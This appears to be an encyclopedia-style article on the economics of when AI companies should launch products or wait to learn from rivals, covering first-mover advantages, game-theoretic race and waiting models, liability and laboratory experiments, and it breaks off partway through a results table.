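# Waiting to Learn from a Rival's AI Launch: Benefits, Costs and Safety

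## The choice between launching first and waiting

A company with an artificial intelligence (AI) product that is ready or nearly ready can launch first, or it can hold the product back and watch what happens to a rival that launches. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its launch post said the aim was to "get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses" (OpenAI, 2022). Its competitor Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, but had not released it, so Anthropic's staff could watch the public use this kind of product while OpenAI took the risk.

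Business researchers argued about this choice long before AI companies faced it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the standard advice was to be first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes how that advice lost its authority after 1988, when Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the research and found sloppy study designs and inconsistent definitions. Lieberman now thinks that being first is better in some circumstances and that nobody can claim more than that.

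A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain in profit, market share or survival from entering a market first. A follower advantage is a gain from entering after a rival, for example by avoiding its mistakes. Lieberman and Montgomery, in the handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, point out that "first" is ambiguous, since a firm can be first to develop a technology, first to sell it, or first to build up a market for it. The usual definition is based on the date of the first commercial product. The distinction matters for AI because a laboratory can have a working system for months before anyone outside sees it. Here, a launch means public deployment, which makes a system available to the general public. Tests inside the company or with selected users do not count.

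### Three reasons for delay

Companies hold products back for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse because from outside they all look like caution.

One reason to wait is to learn from a rival. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in April 2025 that it was cheaper to wait three to six months for the leading laboratories to go first. OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* quotes him as saying that Microsoft's strategy was to "play a very tight second". He was talking about building models, but the same logic applies to launching them. When one firm's launch gives other firms knowledge they don't pay for, economists call that knowledge an information spillover. A firm free-rides when it waits for a rival to bear the cost and risk of finding something out and then uses the result.

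A company may also wait so that it can finish safety work. In this case it learns from its own pre-release testing, which includes internal use, beta tests and attempts to make the system fail. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a test that never raises a false alarm but catches a real fault only some of the time. In the model, a more reliable test makes delay more attractive to a firm with no competitor. If the test's reliability is below a certain level, the firm ignores it and either launches at once or never launches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm with competitors can also lose market share to less cautious firms if it spends extra months testing.

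A company may also wait for fear of starting a race in which rivals release sooner and test less. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that this fear is weaker when the first-mover advantage is small, because companies then have less reason to cut safety work to be first. The paper acknowledges that the advantage in AI may be weak or absent, but analyzes the more pessimistic case.

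Of these three motives for waiting, only the wish to learn from a rival depends on information from others. If a rival launches tomorrow, a company that was waiting to learn gets what it was waiting for. A company in the middle of safety testing still has the same tests to run, under more commercial pressure, and a company that held back to avoid a race no longer has that reason to wait. If no rival ever launches, the company that hoped to learn gains nothing by waiting, while the one that kept testing has a safer product and the one that feared a race has avoided it. Real decisions mix the three motives, and a company has an obvious interest in describing commercial hesitation as prudence.

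### What the first company gains

Lieberman and Montgomery advise suspicion of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name the mechanism behind it. Many pioneers fail outright, so moving first is not enough by itself to give a company an advantage.

The most familiar advantage of launching first comes from customer habit and switching costs. Once an office has trained its staff on one supplier's software, a competitor has to offer enough to make retraining worthwhile. Choi and colleagues expect the same of personal AI agents, because a user who switches must start again with an agent that hasn't learned his habits.

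Own-user learning is the improvement a firm makes using records of its own users that rivals cannot see. The maker of a coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers keep and which they delete. Better suggestions attract more programmers, who generate more records. In *Competing Bandits* (2020), a theoretical study of firms that learn from the customers they attract, competition amplifies a relatively small data advantage until one firm takes most of the market. It is uncertain how closely real AI markets match this model. The effect weakens if rivals can get similar data elsewhere, or if more data soon stops improving the product.

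A company that moves early can secure scarce resources. Microsoft gained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models by funding the company when it was a small laboratory, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*. Preemption means launching early to take a position before a rival can, whether that position is with a partner, in a distribution channel or in customers' minds. The position may not last. Semafor concludes that Microsoft moved first with its assistant, Copilot, but then lost the lead to ChatGPT, Claude and the code editor Cursor.

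Reputation helps the first mover because buyers judge later products against the one they met first. Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which became the standard for its category. Lieberman and Montgomery also list network effects, where a product such as a social network becomes more useful as more people join.

A leading AI laboratory can benefit from its best model before launching it, by using it to build the next one. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by about six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the remark as evidence that leading laboratories work for a while with capabilities that everyone else will get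 later. A company in that position gives up less than it seems to by delaying a launch, because it is already using the model internally.

### What a follower gains

Followers usually pay less for development. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Edwin Mansfield's 1981 finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and did so within four years in 60 percent of cases.

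Later entrants also know that demand exists. Google entered internet search several years after the pioneers, when it was already clear that people wanted to search the web. Later entrants can also see what went wrong for earlier ones. The American broadcaster CBS introduced a colour television system that failed largely because it did not work with existing black-and-white sets and broadcasts. Colour television took off only when RCA introduced a compatible system.

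The pioneer also pays to educate the public. When Glaxo launched the ulcer drug Zantac in the early 1980s, buyers had already learned from an earlier drug what such medicines could do, so Glaxo could focus its marketing on why Zantac was better. Regulators learn from the pioneer too, so the second company to seek permission for driverless taxis in a city may deal with officials who already know which questions to ask.

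A firm does not get these benefits just by waiting. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff in August 2025 that "We've rarely been first", and reminded them that there was a PC before the Mac and a smartphone before the iPhone. Yet The Star's *Apple CEO tells staff AI is ‘ours to grab’* (2025) also reports that Apple's AI tools, which came out months after those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, were poorly received. Lieberman and Montgomery would attribute such cases to a lack of "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and apply it. A firm builds that ability through its own early research, well before it plans to enter the market. A good follower therefore spends money while it waits, and may still enter after customers have settled on a rival's product.

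### Learning from one's own users and from a rival's

OpenAI's launch post invited people to use the chat window to report harmful answers and cases where the content filter blocked too much or too little. Anyone else could try the product, read complaints in the press and see roughly how popular it was, but could not read those reports or users' conversations.

A firm gets records from its own users only by launching, which is a reason not to wait. Waiting is attractive because the firm might learn from a rival's users, but it can do so only if the rival launches. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), a study centred on robotics, builds its analysis on the same contrast, between firms that each learn only from their own deployments and firms that all draw on a pooled stock of experience. A late entrant starts from nothing when learning is wholly private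 but level with everyone else when it is pooled, and in the pooled case it is hard to see why any firm would hurry to launch for the sake of learning.

AI companies are somewhere in between, and within a few months Suleyman gave arguments for both waiting and launching first. In spring 2026 he spoke of "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", which Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, interprets as partly making the best of Microsoft's position. That advantage came from Microsoft's access to preview versions of the best models, which few followers have. By June he was telling Semafor that to make its models work well with its own coding tools, Microsoft needed "trajectories of actual use", meaning records of people working with them. Microsoft had told employees in some divisions that they would lose access to Anthropic's competing tool,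 Claude Code, partly to save money and partly to get them using Copilot.

### Four things a launch can reveal

A company that waits can hope to learn about four things from a rival's launch: demand, technical feasibility, hazards and regulatory response. It can learn about demand soonest. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, and competitors could see this growth without inside information. But they could not tell from it whether people would want a second chatbot, or theirs in particular.

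A launch shows outsiders that a capability is feasible. Before then, they can only guess at what a laboratory has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI developers, accordingly assumes that internal capabilities become visible to others only after a deployment lag. Once engineers elsewhere know that an approach works, they can commit money to it with more confidence, even if they do not yet know how the rival did it. Competitors can also learn about feasibility without a launch. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory publishes proof that its system has a dangerous capability. Such capabilities are more likely in a laboratory that has passed a technical milestone, so the competitor infers that the laboratory has probably passed it and has more reason to speed up.

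Hazards are harder to learn about from a rival's launch, because a fault in one company's system may not exist in another's. Correlated risk is the degree to which a fault in one system makes the same fault more likely in the other. If a company puts the chance of a serious fault in its own product at 20 percent and the correlation is one half, then under the probabilities that Choi and colleagues use, a failure at the rival raises that figure to 60 percent and a safe launch lowers it to 10 percent. With no correlation, neither event changes it. Their model also assumes that one period of public use settles whether a product is safe. Rare harms take longer to appear, so a few months without incident at a rival are weaker evidence of safety than the model assumes.

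Regulators usually respond last. A follower can see which existing laws they apply to the new product, what evidence they demand and what they punish. But a rule written after one company's accident often binds the whole industry, so the firm that waited learns of the rule early and still has to follow it.

### The basic comparison

A company should wait if the expected value of what it will learn exceeds the profit and position it will lose by waiting. In symbols:

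*V* > *M* + *S*

*V* is the expected value of the information, *M* is the profit missed during the delay, and *S* is the value of the customers, data and standing the company permanently loses. The information has value only if it could change what the company does, so *V* is zero if the company would launch the same product on the same terms whatever happened to its rival.

Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its product has a fault that would cost it $60 million. A rival is about to launch a product so similar that the same fault would come to light there first. Waiting then saves an expected $12 million (*V*). If the delay costs $8 million in missed profit, the company should wait as long as the lasting loss of position is worth less than $4 million. If the products differ enough that the rival's launch would expose the fault only half the time, *V* drops to $6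 million, and launching is better than waiting even if the company would lose no position by waiting. The same is true if the products are alike but there is only a 60 percent chance that the rival launches at all, since *V* is then $7.2 million.

Uncertainty by itself tends to favour waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) shows why in a model of companies deciding when to adopt AI. If the payoff from acting now changes in proportion to future technical progress, its expected value depends only on the average outcome. A firm that waits can act on the good outcomes and skip the bad ones, so a wider spread of outcomes makes waiting more valuable. The model also lets a firm run a pilot to learn now without fully committing.

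But *V* depends on a rival that is making the same calculation. If each company waits for the other, neither learns anything. Choi and colleagues find that this can happen when products share the same risks and testing catches few faults. If each company instead fears losing its position, both may hurry. This can lead to a race to the bottom, in which all firms launch early even though they, or society, would be better off if all waited. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build it even though succeeding has negative expected value.

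A company that correctly weighs its own costs and benefits may still choose a launch time that is wrong for everyone else. Many AI harms fall on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of this market failure: when someone uses an image generator to make fake intimate pictures, the developer does not pay for the harm to the victim. Users also often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and a company weighing a delay ignores the loss of that gain. For a firm without competitors, Choi and colleagues show that private and social timing agree exactly when the harm the firm does not pay for, divided by the harm it does, equals the users' benefit divided by the firm's profit. If a disaster would cost society $100 million and the firm would pay $20 million of it, the harm ratio is four, so the firm will be too ready to launch if users gain less than four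 times what it earns.

Competition adds two more gaps between a company's interests and society's. Much of *S* is a transfer, because the customers a company loses by waiting go to another company. A large loss for the company may therefore be close to nothing for society, which makes companies launch too early. But spillovers encourage companies to wait too long, because a launch shows competitors what works and what breaks, and they don't pay the company for that information.

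## Economic models of when to launch

Two older families of economic models have opposite implications for when to launch. In a preemption game, going first is an advantage, so each firm tries to act just before its rival. In the classic version, which Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published in 1985, firms decide when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. A firm alone in its market would wait for the cost to drop. But if a firm expects its rival to adopt in June, it has reason to adopt in May, which gives the rival reason to adopt in April. The date keeps getting earlier until adopting first, at the higher cost, is worth no more than adopting second.

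Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale's 1994 model describes a waiting game among firms that each have private information about whether an investment is worthwhile. A firm that invests reveals some of its information, so each firm would rather see what the others do before investing. But they can't all be certain to wait, because then they would learn nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, each firm delays with some probability, and worthwhile investments may never be made. Past a certain number of firms, adding more only increases the number that wait.

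The two incentives can operate together. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a 2002 model of research competition by Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty makes rivals hold back together, like marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint. The model by Choi and colleagues gives the fullest treatment of both incentives for AI launches.

### Two firms and two periods

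Two identical firms each have an AI product ready. There are two periods, which can stand for this year and next year. A firm can launch this year, or wait and decide next year. Six numbers describe the situation:

- *λ* (lambda) is the probability that a product is unsafe.
- *L* is the liability, meaning what the firm itself pays if it launches an unsafe product. The unit is one year's profit from a safe product with no competitor, so *L* = 2 means two years of such profit.
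- *β* (beta) is the accuracy of pre-release testing, the probability that a test finds a fault if there is one. A safe product always passes.
- *ρ* (rho) is the correlated risk, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for products that are either both safe or both unsafe.
- *k* is the share of the market that a firm keeps if it launched a year before its rival. It lies between one half and one, and it can reflect switching costs or the value of user data.
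- *δ* (delta) is the weight of next year's profits relative to this year's.

If a firm launches this year, everyone knows by the end of the year whether its product is safe. A safe product stays on sale. A faulty one causes harm, and the firm then pays *L* and withdraws it, which prevents further harm. A firm that waits spends the year testing and keeps the result to itself. Next year, it decides whether to launch based on its own test result and what happened to any rival that launched. Firms selling at the same time split the market, and each bears liability in proportion to its share. The model has no intermediate steps, such as a limited release or a published safety warning.

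On average, a launch this year makes money this year only if *λ* is below 1/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50 percent when *L* = 1 and 10 percent when *L* = 9. Below it, each firm does best to launch at once whatever its rival does, and both doing so also maximizes their combined profit, so there is no dilemma.

Above the line, a firm that launches this year expects to lose money this year. It may still launch, because a year of public use will show for certain whether the product is good, and the firm can then keep it or drop it. Launching first also gives the firm the larger share *k* if a rival follows. But if the firm waits, its own tests or the rival's launch may show whether the product is good at less risk.

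### A worked example

Every profit below comes from Choi and colleagues' formulas for perfectly correlated products (*ρ* = 1), but the numbers are not theirs. In this example, the two years count equally (*δ* = 1) and an accident costs the firm one year's profit (*L* = 1). The chance of a fault is 59 percent, and tests catch 80 percent of faults.

Suppose both firms launch this year. The products are safe with probability 0.41, in which case each firm earns half the market for two years, a total of 1. They are faulty with probability 0.59, in which case each firm pays half of *L*, or 0.5. Each firm's expected profit is 0.41 − 0.295 = 0.115.

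If both firms wait and the products are safe, each earns half the market for one year, which is worth 0.205 on average. If the products are faulty, a firm still launches one time in five, when its own test misses the fault. It then pays half the accident cost if the rival's test also missed the fault, and the whole cost if the rival stayed out. The expected loss is 0.59 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.106, which leaves each firm with an expected payoff of 0.099.

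If only one firm launches this year, it earns 0.41 × (1 + *k*) − 0.59. The follower learns from the leader's year whether both products are safe, so it takes no risk and earns 0.41 × (1 − *k*).

| Leader's share *k* | Test accuracy *β* | Each, if both launch early | Lone leader | Follower | Each, if both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.087 | 0.144 | 0.099 | Neither launches early |
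| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.123 | 0.099 | One launches early |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.099 | Both launch early |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.115 | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.176 | Both or neither |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.041 | 0.176 | Both launch early |

At *k* = 0.65 neither firm launches early. A firm that launched early while its rival waited would earn 0.087, less than the 0.099 it earns if both wait. Yet one early launch would raise the two firms' combined profit from 0.198 to 0.230, because it would serve as an experiment that benefits the follower more than the leader. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, meaning that fewer firms launch early than would maximise combined profit.

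At *k* = 0.7 the leader's share is just large enough for one firm to launch early. That firm earns 0.107, compared with 0.099 if both wait, while the follower earns 0.123. Both firms would therefore rather follow, and the model does not determine which one leads. If each launches with the probability that leaves the other indifferent, that probability is about one half, and roughly a quarter of the time nobody launches early. Exactly one firm launches early only when *k* is between about 0.68 and 0.72. On these numbers, a small increase in the share of the market a leader keeps can move the firms from both waiting to both launching early.

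At *k* = 0.8 both firms launch, since following now yields only 0.082. Rushing doesn't harm them, because their combined payoff of 0.230 is the highest they can reach when tests catch 80 percent of faults.

With tests that catch 95 percent of faults, waiting becomes much more attractive, and each firm earns 0.176 if both wait. But at *k* = 0.8, a firm that expects its rival to launch still does better by launching too, earning 0.115 rather than 0.082. Both firms waiting and both firms rushing are therefore equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". At *k* = 0.9, launching pays more whatever the rival does, so both firms launch and each earns 0.115 instead of the 0.176 it would earn if both waited. In this case, better testing doesn't slow the firms down, but it increases how much they lose by rushing.

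The results in this example also depend heavily on the firms keeping their test results secret. At *β* = 0.8, a single firm with no competitor would wait, because waiting is worth 0.292 to it and launching 0.230. Two firms that wait do worse than the single firm because a fault can slip through at either company. If they pooled their results, a fault would reach the public only when both tests missed it, and their combined profit from waiting would rise from 0.198 to 0.386. Choi and colleagues' benchmark of maximum combined profit lets the firms coordinate their launch dates but not share what their tests found. Some of the early launches that look desirable by that benchmark are therefore a substitute for sharing information the firms already have.

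### When firms rush and when they hold back

Choi and colleagues analyze the general case with *L* = *δ* = 1, where the problem arises only when the fault probability is above 50 percent. As *λ* rises above that level, the market passes through three regimes.

In the race-to-the-bottom regime, both firms may launch early even though their combined profit would be highest if neither did. This regime applies whenever *k*, the share of the market that a leader keeps, is greater than *λ*/(2 − 2*λ), where *λ* is the probability of a fault. At a fault probability of 55 percent, a race is possible only if the leader keeps more than about 61 percent of the market. The threshold rises to 75 percent at a fault probability of 60 percent, and to about 93 percent at 65 percent. Above two thirds, no first-mover advantage is large enough to make a race possible.

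The insufficient-entry regime lies below that line. In it, firms forgo early launches that might increase their combined profit. The regime ends at a fault probability of about 73 percent. Beyond that point, the product is so risky that neither competing nor cooperating firms launch early, so competition doesn't distort the launch decision.

A distortion can arise within a regime, but whether it does depends on test accuracy and correlation. In the example, *k* = 0.8 falls in the race regime but produces a harmful race only with the better test. The regime boundaries also assume that when rushing and waiting are both equilibria, the firms settle on the one they both prefer. If fear of missing out can lead them to the other, the danger zone is much larger and includes products whose risks are unrelated.

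Greater correlation tends to make both problems worse. Similar products are more likely to be safe together, in which case the firms compete directly next year, when an early lead is worth most. The firms also learn less by launching both, so the benefit of an early launch to the pair shrinks while the private reward for preemption grows. In the insufficient-entry regime, similarity makes the rival's launch a better substitute for one's own, which strengthens the temptation to free-ride. Choi and colleagues think AI is unusually exposed to these problems because so many products are adaptations of a few foundation models (large general-purpose models), and a flaw in one of those can appear in everything built on it.

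The better a firm's own tests are, the less it gains from watching a rival. In the example, where the chance of a fault is 59 percent, suppose that a firm's product has passed its test but the rival's has failed in public. If the test catches 80 percent of faults, the rival's failure stops the firm from launching only if the correlation is above about 0.59. If the test catches 95 percent, the correlation has to be above about 0.88. Below those levels the firm launches anyway, so it gains nothing by waiting. A company with excellent tests therefore has little reason to wait to see whether a rival's product fails, unless the two products are nearly identical.

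Firms can also wait for reasons other than learning. If the products are unrelated and a leader keeps no lasting advantage, a firm may wait because a rival that launches a risky product will probably fail and leave the market to the firm that waited. From outside, this looks the same as waiting to learn from the rival's experience.

### What would be best for society

So far the standard has been the firms' combined profit. To measure the effect on society, Choi and colleagues also count the benefit to users, and they count the full harm from an accident, *D*, instead of only the part the firm pays. They find that one early launch is never better for society than two. If one firm is going to launch early anyway, a second early launch adds information and, under the model's assumptions, no extra harm in the first year.

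That leaves a choice between both firms launching early and neither doing so. When *D* is large and the two years count about equally, neither should launch early, because waiting exposes the public only to the faults that tests miss rather than to every fault. Launching early can be the better choice for both if next year matters much more than this year, because accidents after a delay happen next year.

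For very harmful products, then, a race to the bottom that hurts the firms also hurts everyone else. Insufficient entry, however, can hurt the firms while benefiting society. In the example with *k* = 0.65, the firms lose profit by waiting for each other, but under the paper's welfare formulas, society gains from their delay once the full harm from an accident exceeds about 1.09 times one year's total benefit to firms and users. If users gain as much as the firm earns, this threshold is a little over twice what the firm pays for an accident. So when accidents mainly harm outsiders, free-riding can produce the delay a regulator would have ordered.

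Choi and colleagues propose two steps. The government should first set liability by the same rule that aligns a single firm's launch timing with what is best for society, *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*), where *C* is users' benefit relative to the firm's profit. This aligns the firms' combined interest with society's, but each firm still has a private reason to launch first. The second step is therefore to reduce the first-mover advantage and make products less alike. For this, they suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and more computing power and data for academic researchers.

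In the example, a small increase in liability can change the outcome. With *k* = 0.9 and the 95 percent test, raising *L* from 1 to just over 1.02 makes mutual waiting possible, and mutual waiting is the only outcome when *L* is above about 1.25. The second step, reducing both *k* and *ρ*, is harder to get right. Open-weight models lower *k* by giving customers an alternative to the leader, but if many firms build on the same open model, their faults become more alike and *ρ* rises. Choi and colleagues recommend reducing both without discussing this tension. They concede that governments have few tools for changing either variable, and say that direct rules based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be warranted.

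To set liability or approve a launch, a regulator also has to know how risky the product is, and the developer may know more or believe something different. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study this disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risk well. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, a tax equal to the expected harm fails because regulators cannot observe developers' beliefs. Guerreiro and his coauthors instead propose separate rules for two stages, experiments and public release.

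### Where the assumptions matter

The model assumes that two firms that launch the same faulty product each pay half of *L*, as though they had caused a single accident between them. A firm's expected loss this year is therefore smaller if its rival launches too. If each firm paid in full for its own failure, launching together would give each of them 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 in the example. Following would then be better at every value of *k*, so at most one firm would launch early. Full payment seems more realistic where two chatbots each injure their own users. Splitting the cost fits better where the harm depends on the number of users and the two firms divide a fixed total between them.

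The model's assumption that one period of public use reveals everything does not fit rare or slow harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, treat learning about such harms more realistically. In their model, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes it slightly less likely that one is. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology will lead to a disaster, and that such a disaster would arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year. One calm year lowers the 20 percent only to about 18, and ten calm years lower it to about 8. A follower that waits one year therefore gives up a year of profit for very little information. It might sensibly launch at once or wait much longer, but it is hard to justify a short wait by the information gained.

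#### Harm that a firm cannot undo

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a faulty product and stop the harm. If it can't, it loses most of its private reason to launch early, because finding a fault doesn't help a firm that can't act on it. In the example, if the accident cost recurred in the second year, both firms would lose 0.18 by launching early, and a firm that launched early alone would lose at least 0.36 however much of the market it kept. Irreversible harm would therefore deter early launches if the firms paid for the harm as it continued.

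Acemoglu and Lensman study the case in which firms don't bear all the damage from a disaster. In their model, an economy can switch each sector from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched are stuck with the new technology. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might prove impossible to remove even if they turned out to make pupils learn less. A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck, which is the loss multiplied by the chance that disaster arrives now and by the chance that the sector can't switch back.

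Because the sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer, this rule produces gradual adoption, starting with the least dangerous uses and extending to others as years pass without a disaster. Under mild assumptions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the model, when potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, at least after an initial period. The damage a misused technology can do grows with its capabilities, and when the technology's value is growing fast, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

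Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too fast, and sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so that sector might adopt AI early when it should adopt it last. Taxes tailored to each sector would fix this. If a government can't tailor them, it can still do some good by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This suggests that there may be no single right launch date, since the same model could be ready for one use years before it is ready for another.

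The case for going slowly depends on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that harms surface only through use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption. In the two-period model in Gans's 2024 draft, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of possible uses in which AI has been adopted, so the planner learns nothing without adoption.

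A simple example in the same spirit shows how reversibility affects the decision. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 40 percent chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. Adopting fully now loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If the planner can reverse course, she keeps AI in the second period only if it has proved safe, which adds 0.6 on average. The total is a gain of 0.4, so she should adopt fully despite the expected first-period loss, because doing so reveals whether AI is safe. If she cannot reverse course, full adoption loses 0.4 over the two periods, and she should not adopt. If the chance of harm is 30 percent and adoption is irreversible, the best choice is about 58 percent adoption in the first period, which gives a fair chance of exposing a problem while limiting how much harmful AI society would be stuck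 with.

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether harms can be discovered before launch or only through use, and the answer probably differs from one harm to another. Testers know what to ask to find out whether a model helps with building weapons, so delaying launch is a good way to learn about that risk if the laboratory actually does the testing. Delay is a poor way to learn what a year of daily conversation does to lonely users, which is much harder to foresee. A company that waits for a rival to launch is relying on use to reveal the harm, as in Gans's model, but the users are the rival's customers.

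#### Learning about demand

In Choi and colleagues' model, everyone knows how profitable a safe product would be, but real followers also watch a rival to learn whether anyone wants the product. Adding this uncertainty would make waiting more valuable to each firm, and so make insufficient entry more likely. Delay for this reason is also harder to justify, because the company that launches a flop bears most of the loss. Society gains less from caution about flops than from caution about accidents, and loses more when every firm waits for another to try, because users go without something they might have liked. The model's finding that large harms justify waiting applies to dangerous products, and doesn't justify waiting by a company that is only unsure of its market.

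### When everyone shares the disaster

In all of these models, a firm that stays out of the market escapes liability for a rival's accident. Tan instead models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where a failure would ruin both, whichever one launched.

Take his simplest case, in which the winner gets the whole prize. Let the prize be worth *P*, the chance that the system is safe be *p*, the cost of launching be *I*, and each player's loss in a disaster be *D*. The player who launches can expect

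*pP* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

and the player who comes second can expect

−(1 − *p*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading beats following whenever *pP* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be. With a launch cost of 10 and an 80 percent chance of safety, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 12.5. If each player would lose 100 in a disaster, a launch has positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 37.5. If each would lose 1,000, that second threshold rises to 262.5, while the first stays at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, which widens as the disaster gets worse, the "suicide region", because players there launch even though they expect to lose by it.

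In the worked example, by contrast, a larger loss from failure discouraged early launches, because a firm that stayed out lost nothing from its rival's accident. Tan, however, compares launching only with letting the rival launch first. Suppose the prize is 20 and the disaster would mean a loss of 100. Launching is worth −14 and coming second is worth −20, so a player who is sure that the rival is about to launch should go first. But if neither launches, both get zero, so a player who expects the rival to hold back should hold back too. This is the same kind of trap as the fear-of-missing-out case, in which players can reach a good outcome if they trust each other. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because he is describing a race already under way. He acknowledges a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from disaster exceeds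 the advantage of being first. The size of the disaster therefore affects how much the players would gain from trusting each other, even if it can't create that trust.

In Tan's model, a player's confidence in its own system can be dangerous. Suppose a player believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster costs 100, launching first appears to reduce the player's expected loss by 10. That covers the whole cost of launching, so the player would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. The worse the potential disaster, the more such a player hurries. Each side can believe its own system is the safer one, so both may hurry in the name of safety.

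Tan's remedies work by breaking the symmetry. A liability that falls only on the player who launches does not cancel out, and it aligns private and social incentives when it equals 2*D*, the players' combined loss. Tan admits that nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin, and he regards partial liability as useful mainly for severe accidents that society would survive. Sharing the prize also works, and in the example with a disaster loss of 100, guaranteeing the second player 40 percent of the prize would be enough. He doubts that a limited accident would slow the race by itself, because it would change beliefs about *D* but not the rewards.

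*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but in this model high risk restrains the firms. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their AI capabilities, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and in most versions it grows with the gap. This gives the leader a reason to pause, since pausing reduces the danger for both firms. In Tan's model, holding back does not reduce the danger, because the rival immediately makes an equally risky launch.

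When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by pausing even if its rival never does. In between, both racing and mutual restraint can be equilibria. In the paper's example of this middle range, one firm starts slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. In units of its initial profit, the leader gets 0.345 by racing at once. If it slows to the pace of safety research and the rival does the same after catching up, it gets about 0.37 by the paper's formulas. If the rival never slows down, and the leader resumes racing once the rival has caught up, the leader gets 0.340. The loss from unreturned restraint is small, but enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

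Launch timing matters in one version of this model because a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys. During that lag, a firm can break an understanding to go slowly and build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. In the middle range, restraint survives only if the lag is short enough. Rivals can't distinguish a laboratory that is withholding a powerful system to run more tests from one that is secretly racing ahead, since they see only that neither has launched. The paper suggests that firms could reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems.

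## Laboratory experiments on waiting and racing

The models above assume that firms work out exactly what waiting is worth and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying them to play simplified versions of the games. In most of these experiments, people choose when to invest and can watch others first. In a newer experiment, pairs of people race each other, and the faster way to move is also the riskier one.

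### Watching before investing

Ivanov, Levin and Peck (2009), in *Hindsight, Foresight, and Insight*, tested whether players free-ride on what others reveal by investing. Two students each decided whether to make an investment that was equally likely to return 10 or nothing, and the return was the same for both. Each student got a private hint that was right 70 percent of the time, and investing cost each of them either 3.5 or 6.5. A student could invest at once or wait a round to see whether the other invested, but each round of waiting reduced any profit by 10 percent.

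Suppose each student knows only his own cost. With a good hint and a low cost, he expects to make 3.5 and should invest at once, because nothing he could learn by waiting would change his decision. Even if he learned that the other student had a bad hint, the two hints would cancel out and he would still expect to make 1.5. With a good hint and a high cost, he expects to make only 0.5, so he should wait and invest only if the other student has invested.

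*Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games* (Ivanov, Levin and Peck, 2012) reports how the 78 students played this version. The table shows the share who invested, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

| Hint and cost | Invested at once | Invested next round, after the other invested | Invested next round, after the other waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good hint, low cost | 77% (100%) | 89% (100%) | 60% (100%) |
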